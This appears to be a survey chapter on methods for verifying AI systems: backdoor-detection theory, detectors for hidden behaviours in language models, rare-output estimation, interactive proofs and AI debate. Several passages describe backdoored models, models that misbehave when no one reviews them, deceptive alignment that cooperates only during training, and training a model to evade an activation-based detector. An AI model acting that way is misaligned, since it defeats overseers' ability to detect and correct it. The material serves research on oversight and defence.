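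For broader aims, people may not agree on what claim to verify. Großmann separates three difficulties: deciding whose values should count, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their wishes change, partly under the influence of AI systems. Even the narrow aim of removing bias from a model requires contested choices. Großmann cites a 2016 method that removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". A verifier could check a model against a list of forbidden associations, but people would first have to agree on the list.

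## Detecting hidden behaviour on rare inputs

Proving that a claim holds for every input to a large network is usually impractical, even with the network's full code. But an overseer may not need the proof if they can recognize a dangerous input when it arrives and withhold the model's answer. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain rare inputs, called *triggers*, and normally on nearly all others. Someone may plant one deliberately, for instance by tampering with the training data. Some researchers worry that ordinary training could also produce similar behaviour by accident.

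### The detection game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know the function class:

1. The attacker, who also knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger x*.
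3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second.

The defender has white-box access and can draw random inputs. Its *confidence* is its probability of winning against the best attacker, which is 1/2 if it guesses.

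The defender judges one input because judging the whole function may be hopeless. One example is the class containing the all-zero filter on ten-bit strings and every filter that flags exactly one such string. A defender who receives a filter that flags one string cannot tell whether it is unaltered or was made by altering the all-zero filter. But a defender who also receives an input can reject that input if the filter flags it. A random input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the flagged string, while an altered filter almost always flags its trigger. The defender therefore wins about 99.9% of the time, although certifying the all-zero filter in this class takes 1,024 queries.

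The order of the first two steps matters too. If the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing f, the attacker could let f flag only x* and let f* flag only some other random string. In both cases the defender would receive a filter that flags one random string, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the filter was f or f*. Such an attacker removes an existing exception instead of adding one. When the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f, it is a typical input for f, so f's output there is often predictable from its outputs elsewhere.

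### A threshold set by the VC dimension

For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can reach is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. Their proof shows that the defender can achieve at least 1 − 15dε and, unless guessing does better, at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

Suppose d is 1,000,000. If the attacker may alter one input in a billion, dε is 0.001, so the confidence is 99.9% ignoring the constants, or between 98.5% and 99.95% with them. If the attacker may alter one input in 100,000, dε is 10 and the defender can do no better than guess at random.

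Rarer triggers are easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to catch with random testing. The defender does not have to find the trigger, and the rest of the function better predicts what the output should have been when the attacker alters fewer inputs.

The defence makes such predictions repeatedly:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
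2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the input in question.
3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

The second step uses a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 examples, it errs on a new random input with probability at most d/m. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but it would also be more likely to contain an altered input, whose false label could make the prediction wrong. A sample of 1/(5ε) examples contains an altered input with probability at most 1/5. With enough votes, it is very unlikely that a quarter or more of them come from such samples.

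The remaining errors come from predictions that fail even with correct labels. The average failure rate is d/m, or about 5dε. If the defender has f, a mistake requires more than half of the votes to be wrong, which happens with probability at most 2d/m. If the defender has f*, failed predictions on another quarter of the votes could be enough to cause a mistake, and this happens with probability at most 4d/m. The average of these two bounds is 3d/m, or about 15dε. If d is one million and ε is one in a billion, each vote uses 200 million examples, so a thousand votes use 200 billion.

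Christiano and colleagues also give a defence without voting. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favouring those close to the suspect function, and checks whether the two agree on the input. One pick is enough, but the guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

Shattering limits how confident the defender can be. Take d inputs that the class shatters, meaning that it contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and the last one the remaining probability, then labels the d − 1 inputs by coin tosses. If the trigger is one of these, f* flips its label. Flipping one label in a random list produces another equally likely list, so even a defender who reads every label cannot tell whether one was flipped. The input is one of the d − 1 with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender then loses half the time.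 If (d − 1)ε exceeds 1, the attacker spreads the probability evenly over the d − 1 inputs, and the defender always has to guess.

### Defence with limited computing power

The 1994 prediction method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions.

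The converse fails, at least when functions may consult a shared source of random bits. One counterexample is a class of 2^n functions whose outputs are all independent coin tosses. No efficient algorithm can learn this class, but any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close to f, and a defender who always accepts wins. In a less trivial version, each function's description also lists one exceptional input with its own output, and the defender only needs to check whether the given input is the listed one.

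Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches to a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a 2^(−k) fraction of them. The defender counts the bits the tree checks on the given input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is below one in ten billion. A leaf of f that takes 17 or more checks receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so all such leaves together receive less than 1% of inputs. Suppose also that on the trigger f checks j bits and f* checks k. At least a share 2^(−(j+k)) of all inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, and f and f* disagree on every one of them. This share cannot exceed ε, so j + k must be at least 34. For 99% of triggers j is at most 16, which makes k at least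 18. So a defender who rejects any input that takes 17 or more checks is right at least 99% of the time. This defender runs the tree once and draws no examples, while any learning algorithm for these trees takes far longer.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence *mechanistic* because it looks at how the function computes its output. They hope that such defences exist for other classes, but simple versions can fail. One simple version for logical formulas looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a single altered input that defeats this check, because every combination at every gate occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs.

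Under cryptographic assumptions, some models have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection finds, although a defender with unlimited computing time could detect it.

A user can sometimes repair a suspect function without looking for its triggers. Self-correction repairs a damaged parity filter this way, using a few queries for each input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that this efficiency depends on the input distribution. If the inputs may follow any distribution, building a clean function by querying the suspect one takes as many examples as learning from random samples, up to a constant factor.

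### Detectors for language models

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) tests a detector that, like the voting defence, learns a normal version of the suspect model and looks for disagreement. The auditor starts from a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the copy should not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then ranks new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

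The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking of the groups from 0 to 1, with the highest scores for rankings that put the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour first. Scores for eight models with planted backdoors were 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. One of these models quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, as did prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises, so an auditor can notice a problem without finding the exact trigger.

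The detector did much worse on two Chinese models suspected of political censorship, scoring 0.30 and 0.22 against a random score of 0.16. It is also not expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts that would reveal it. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to known triggers, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The most successful attempt moved the Harry Potter prompts from first place to 86th, but the model then responded to only 13% of its triggers. They tried this on only one behaviour, and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

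*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector that works on the whole model and needs examples of the suspected behaviour, but not its trigger. The method trains the model on these examples while updating only a random share of the model's trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it than one that does not.

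The researchers first built five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, for example by leaving out obvious safety warnings, while the other never did. Ten standard prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two. Training 5% of the parameters separated all five pairs. The method also separated seven models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours, from the model they were built on. In this test, the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour, but the researchers had selected models that showed it clearly.

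The most realistic test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of its parameters were trained, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The best share of parameters to train also varied between behaviours. Finally, an auditor can use the method only to test for behaviours that someone has already thought of.

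### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

An overseer may also want to estimate how often a model would produce a bad output that is too rare to turn up in a random sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this *low probability estimation*. They tested methods for estimating how often a given word or word fragment would be the top prediction of one-, two- and four-layer transformers on random prompts. They measured the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with 4.3 billion runs per distribution of prompts, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

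*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a different distribution q, under which the output is more common, and corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, each prompt x that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, suppose an output has probability one in a million and q makes every prompt that produces it 10,000 times as likely. Then 10,000 draws give about 100 hits, each counting as 1/10,000, and averaging over all the draws gives an estimate of about one in a million. With the same number of draws, ordinary sampling would most likely give no hits.

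This works only if the overseer can find prompts that produce the output. *Activation extrapolation* avoids the search by fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to its extremes. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the overseer can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

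In their tests, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both beat ordinary sampling. But they had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, the worst kind of error for an auditor looking for danger. Their own method moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. It had the lowest error on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate.

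Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a harmful answer can be rare even for a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes harmful answers more common by altering the model's activations, and then applies importance sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for probabilities around one in 10,000. Their own method alters the model's weights instead. In the setting where they could best check the results, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, even with training included. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters,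 the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 16.

The probability of a rare event can be estimated without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how each layer changes the distribution of activations, tracking averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics. In one test, the calculation used as much computation as sampling the network 5,695 times, and its relative error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. But these networks had random weights, and the accuracy guarantees do not extend to trained ones.

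Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates to look for a model that behaves well only during testing. The overseer would choose a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. If only one 300-bit string triggers the behaviour, its probability under the uniform distribution is about 5 × 10^(−91), whereas the smallest probabilities in the experiments on language models are about 10^(−9). The estimates are also not proven upper bounds.

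### How real models differ from the worst case

The attacker in the game may choose any function in the class, including one with a single isolated exception. Training gives an attacker less control. In experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues, planted behaviours often also affected the model's activations on related prompts, which helps a defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are also not subject to the cryptographic limit. Training is an efficient learning procedure, so it cannot teach a model a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. The paper's theorem applies only to efficiently learnable classes, and an attacker who edits the weights directly is not restricted to them.

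A real defender may be worse off in other ways. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops cooperating when they are absent. The trigger in that case is not drawn at random, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. A defence that learns a fresh copy of the model may also fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in mechanistic defences, which might recognize the computation the model uses to detect training. However, a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game does not receive.

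## Short proofs and interactive proofs of long computations

It may be infeasible to find an input that triggers hidden behaviour, but anyone given one can confirm it by running the model once. Such an input is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that is easy to check however hard it was to find. For example, the numbers 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime, because their product is 8,051. The class NP consists of the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Checking a certificate does not require knowing how it was found, so an overseer can accept one from a system far more capable than itself.

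### A proof of 17 million lines

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, and it can settle a claim about infinitely many cases. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

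Lean's *kernel* is a small program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and fills 62 gigabytes when exported in full. One independent checker accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64.

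A checker with a bug could accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner's faster checker therefore comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, assuming standard set theory. Breitner has not yet seen an AI system try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

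People still have to read the statement. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, states the Riemann hypothesis in one line: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1, where ζ is undefined, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere. A reader must also trust the definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the definitions and the formal statement before anyone had a proof, and experts had vetted the statement. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

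Small slips can change what a statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it has no valid proof. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is a greater danger for an overseer.

Some statements take far more reading. An AI system has also proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

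How much an overseer must read depends on the claim and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it. Understanding the proof is a separate task. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with AI help, still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

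### Questions in place of a written proof

Many claims have no known short certificate. One can show that some setting of 100 variables makes a logical formula true by naming the setting, but showing that no setting does may require working through a vast number of cases.

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, are another way to check a long computation. The verifier asks an untrusted prover random questions and accepts a small chance of error. In refereed learning, an honest rival points out at each step which half of a long sum has a false claimed value. A verifier with only one prover would have to guess the half, and over 300 steps could be sure of only a 2^(−300) chance of guessing right every time. The *sum-check protocol* uses polynomials to remove the need for a rival.

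Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1) add up to 4. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true, but the verifier wants to check it by evaluating g only once.

1. The prover adds up over y alone and sends the result, p₁(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 4x.
2. The verifier checks that p₁ has degree at most 1 and that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 0 + 4 = 4. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, here 5, sends it to the prover and computes p₁(5) = 20.
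3. The prover sends p₂(y) = g(5,y) = 5 + 10y.
4. The verifier checks the degree of p₂ and that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = 5 + 15 = 20. It then draws a second random number, here 7, and computes p₂(7) = 75.
5. The verifier evaluates g(5,7) = 5 + 70 = 75 and accepts, because the two values match.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. The true polynomial 4x would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different polynomial, such as 10x. This passes, since 0 + 10 = 10, but at x = 5 it gives 50 instead of 20. The prover next needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to 50, and sends 5 + 40y. At y = 7 this gives 285, which is 83 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5,7) = 75 and rejects.

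A dishonest prover escapes only by luck. Its first polynomial must differ from 4x, and two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree on at most one of the 101 possible challenges. With probability at least 100/101, the prover is therefore left with another false claim to defend in the second round. There it again has at most one chance in 101 of escaping. The total chance of accepting a false sum is at most

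1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101,

or about 2%. For m variables, degree at most d in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) gives the general bound md/p. With a 128-bit prime, it is negligible even for 300 variables. The verifier then needs 300 rounds and one evaluation to check a sum of 2^300 terms.

The prover must not know a challenge before it sends the polynomial. If it knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 37 + 37x. The values at 0 and 1 sum to 111, which is 10 modulo 101, and the value at 5 is 222, which is 20, the same as the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the false sum.

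### Why low degree matters

The random challenges are effective because the verifier also checks the degree of each polynomial. Suppose the prover could send any function, as a table of 101 values. To defend the false sum of 10, it could take the table of 4x and change only the value at 0, from 0 to 6. The first check would pass, because 6 + 4 = 10. The altered table agrees with the true one on 100 of the 101 challenges, so the prover would go undetected with probability at least 100/101. If the prover must send polynomials of degree at most 1, the verifier detects the false sum in the first two rounds with probability at least 99/101.

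The adversary argument for universal claims uses the same kind of altered copy. The class of all functions modulo 101 contains these copies, but the class of polynomials of degree at most 1 does not, because its values at any two points determine such a polynomial.

This restriction applies to the messages, while the function being examined can be anything. Every filter on n bits matches exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable, called its *low-degree extension*. For the filter that outputs 1 when two bits differ, this polynomial is x + y − 2xy. Changing one entry in a ten-bit filter's table changes the polynomial at no fewer than 90% of all points modulo 101, although a random query to the filter has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting the altered entry.

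The adversary argument still applies to an overseer with only query access when a filter is encoded this way. To finish a sum-check on the number of strings that a filter flags, the verifier needs the extension's value at a random point, which usually depends on all 1,024 entries. A verifier who has a short formula for the function can compute a suitable polynomial directly from the formula.

Consider again a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

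1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c,

which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The product of all 500 such expressions is 1 only for settings that make the whole formula true. Adding up the product over all 2^100 settings therefore counts the solutions, and the claim "no setting makes this formula true" becomes the claim that the sum is 0. Each clause adds at most 3 to the total degree, so the error is at most 1,500/p. With a 128-bit prime, that is less than one in 10^34, and the prime is also too large for a non-zero count to wrap round to 0.

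The verifier thus needs 100 rounds and one evaluation of the product to certify a claim about every input. The prover, however, may have to add up 2^100 values, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion values per second.

### What one or two provers can establish

Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check "yes" answers with the help of one untrusted prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

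Claims that a circuit has some property on every input of a fixed length are in PSPACE, because a computer can try the inputs one at a time and reuse the same memory. Temporal-logic claims about finite-state systems are also in PSPACE. An overseer with the full description of the circuit or system can therefore verify these claims in polynomial time by interacting with a sufficiently powerful prover. Deciding whether a unique-hard-attention transformer accepts at least one word, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. This problem has no such interactive proof, because some problems that are solvable with exponential memory are not solvable with polynomial memory.

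Two provers can establish more if they cannot communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that MIP, the version of IP with several provers, equals NEXP. NEXP contains problems whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a network of 2^300 nodes, described by a small circuit, so that no two linked nodes share a colour.

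A polynomial-time verifier cannot read such a colouring, but it can question the provers separately and compare their answers. A single prover could adapt each answer to the earlier questions, whereas two separated provers risk contradicting each other unless they answer from the same fixed colouring. A bad colouring might break the rule on only one link among astronomically many, so the provers have to answer from a low-degree encoding, which spreads any violation widely. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) use the same two classes, PSPACE for one prover and NEXP for two, to compare protocols for neural networks that act as provers and verifiers.

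### Keeping the prover's work practical

These theorems allow an honest prover unlimited computing power. In *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, Thaler (2017) points out that nothing in the real world can solve large PSPACE-complete problems in the worst case. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) require the prover only to carry out a feasible computation, and they aim to let the verifier check the result faster than by repeating the work. Their protocol, known as GKR after their initials, dates from 2008.

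GKR treats the computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. A simple way to check the output would be to ask the prover for the two values that feed the last gate, pick one at random, and repeat this for the chosen value until reaching the input. If a claimed value is false, either the two values given for it don't produce it or at least one of them is false. But if only one is false, the verifier might have to pick it at every layer to catch the lie. With 20 layers, the guaranteed chance of doing so is only about one in a million.

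The GKR protocol instead encodes all the gate values in a layer of the circuit as one low-degree polynomial. The verifier uses sum-check to reduce a claim about one layer's polynomial to claims about the next layer's polynomial at random points. It repeats this until it reaches the input, whose polynomial it can evaluate itself.

MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) works through a small circuit that computes (x₁ + x₂) + x₂x₃ modulo 17. On the input (1, 0, 1), the two middle gates have the values 1 and 0, and the output is 1. The polynomial for the middle layer is (1 − u)(1 − v). Sum-check reduces the claim about the output to two claims about this polynomial, that it equals 9 at (7, 11) and 12 at (2, 13). More rounds of sum-check reduce these to two claims about the input's polynomial, 1 − v. Using the same random challenges for both claims keeps the number of claims at two per layer, whereas using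 separate challenges would double it at each layer.

In GKR, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's time grows roughly as the input length times a polynomial in the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. GKR therefore saves the verifier the most time on computations that perform many operations in few layers, as neural networks do.

The verifier needs an exact description of the computation. It must also work out how the gates connect without reading the whole circuit, so the circuit has to be regular enough for a short program to generate its wiring. If the circuit is irregular, the verifier must first read all of it, which takes as much work as running the computation. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier do this reading before it receives the input, but the information it saves can safely be used for only one proof.

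The verifier also needs the exact input, which for a neural network includes the weights. The weights have no short description, even if the architecture is regular. A typical language model uses each weight about once to process one word or word fragment, so reading all the weights to check that step would save little work compared with running it.

### Proofs that a committed network produced an output

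With cryptography, the verifier can avoid reading the weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. At the end of GKR, the verifier needs only a few values of the polynomial that encodes the weights, and the owner can prove that these values match the commitment.

Many such systems produce *SNARKs*, short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) argues that most of the prover's work is committing to data and proving that the data are well formed, and that the fastest systems use sum-check to reduce both kinds of work.

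To remove the interaction, the prover can compute each challenge by applying a cryptographic hash function to its earlier messages. The prover must still be unable to steer the challenges, or it could use the trick with 37 + 37x. The guarantee is therefore weaker than an interactive proof's, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum warn that theoretical results cast serious doubt on whether any actual hash function can justify this step in general.

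Proving a run takes much longer than the run itself. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A graphics processor can run a model of that size on a prompt in about a second, so the proof took hundreds of times as long. The proof covers a version of the network with rounded numbers, because these systems calculate with integers modulo a prime.

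A valid proof shows that particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input. If a lending model rejects every applicant from one postcode, its owner can prove that each rejection is the model's actual output, but the proof gives no evidence that the rejections were fair or correct.

To certify merit this way, the overseer has to turn it into an exact computation, which is straightforward for a claim about an average. After the owner commits to the weights, the auditor draws 18,400 labelled examples, and the owner proves the model's output on each. At 15 minutes per proof, this would take 4,600 hours for a language model like the one in the 2024 test, but far less for a small lending model. The result still depends on the auditor's labels and has the usual sampling error.

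A claim that a function is the best in its class can also be reduced to a computation on a fixed sample, as when Gur and colleagues use GKR to delegate learning. Proving a claim about all 300-bit inputs one run at a time would take 2^300 proofs, so the owner needs a shorter argument, such as the bounds that neural-network verifiers compute. Nobody has an exact formula for whether an answer is helpful or honest, so a protocol for checking such claims has to use human judgement.

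## Debate and other protocols that rest on human judgement

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 1,024 clauses, and a client will sign it only if a competent lawyer would accept every clause. The client doesn't want to pay the lawyer to read the whole contract. Researchers model the lawyer as a *judgement oracle*, a function that answers one question at a time and whose inner workings nobody can see. Checking the contract is then an ordinary computation that asks the oracle about each of the 1,024 clauses and outputs 1 if every answer is yes.

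The sum-check protocol cannot verify this computation directly. In the last step, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a random point and cannot calculate it without a formula for the lawyer's judgement. The lawyer cannot supply the value either, because the random point does not correspond to any clause.

A protocol *relativizes* if it works whatever function the oracle computes. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. This is the adversary argument again, since for each clause there is a possible lawyer who would reject only that clause. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*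 (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the result holds even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

### Debate and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI model that argues for the opposite answer. A *defender* claims the contract is acceptable, and a *challenger* disputes this by naming one clause. The lawyer reads only that clause. If the contract is acceptable, any clause the challenger names will pass, but if it isn't, a challenger that knows the lawyer's standards can name one that fails, much as the honest rival does in refereed learning.

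Some claims need several turns. Suppose the contract must protect the client against fire and flood. Clause 1 or 2 might cover fire, and clause 3 or 4 might cover flood, so the claim has the form

(1 or 2) and (3 or 4).

The challenger picks a risk that it says the contract doesn't cover, the defender picks a clause that it says does cover it, and the lawyer judges that clause. If the lawyer would approve clauses 2 and 3, the defender can win whichever risk the challenger picks. If the lawyer would approve neither 3 nor 4, the challenger can win by picking flood. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this game for any circuit of ANDs and ORs. In a circuit with 20 alternating layers, a claim can depend on about a million judgements, but the debate takes only 20 moves and one judgement.

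A similar game can decide every problem in PSPACE. A program with limited memory may run for 2^300 steps, but a short message can describe its memory at any moment.

1. The defender states the contents of the memory halfway through the run.
2. The challenger picks the half of the run that it says is wrong.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains, and the judge checks that step.

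If the defender's claim about the result is false, its account of at least one half is also false, and a perfect challenger picks a false half. After 300 rounds, the judge only has one step to check. Irving and colleagues therefore conclude that every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Conversely, a computer can explore all possible moves one line of play at a time, reusing its memory, so debates of polynomial length can only decide problems in PSPACE. The argument still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, because if the last step is a judgement, the judge can ask the oracle about it.

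### How much the judge has to read

The *debate query complexity* of a function is the fewest bits a judge must read from the input and the debate to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep this number low through *cross-examination*. The defender writes down the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the function, and the challenger names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. This takes log₂m + 3 bits for a circuit of m gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

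Their main theorem is an exact characterization:

PSPACE/poly = {functions with debate query complexity of order log n}.

PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length, where the hint depends only on the input length n. For these problems, the debaters can cross-examine the judge's own computation, which has polynomial size. Conversely, a judge who reads at most a·log₂n bits looks in fewer than n^a places across all possible debates, so the hint can contain a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do.

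If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log₂n bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge make random choices lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

These numbers are in bits, and reading one bit of a transcript may take much less effort than making a human judgement. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave judgement oracles and weaker debaters as open problems.

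### Debaters with limited computing power

Finding the false half of a run of 2^300 steps may take exponential work, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial work, even if its opponent can do exponentially more. The defender writes out the whole computation, including every answer from the oracle. The challenger repeats the work and stops at a step it disputes. The judge checks only that step, which for the contract takes one judgement.

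People do not always give the same answer twice, so the protocol also has a version for an oracle that answers at random. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

1. At each step, the defender states the probability that the result is 1.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum decides the result, so neither debater can steer it alone.
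3. If the challenger disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated independent judgements and compares the estimate with the defender's.

The number of repeated judgements depends on how sensitive the computation is. If shifting every judgement's probability by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the proof uses 192d² ln 100 judgements, where d = 150K. This number does not grow with the length of the computation, but it is about 20 million for K = 1. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of judgements scales, but a practical version would need much smaller constants.

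The debaters also have to write out the entire argument. For a large change to a program, that means documenting why every piece of the code works. In *recursive debate*, the defender instead splits a claim into subclaims, and the debaters discuss only one of them further, so they don't have to write out most of the argument.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

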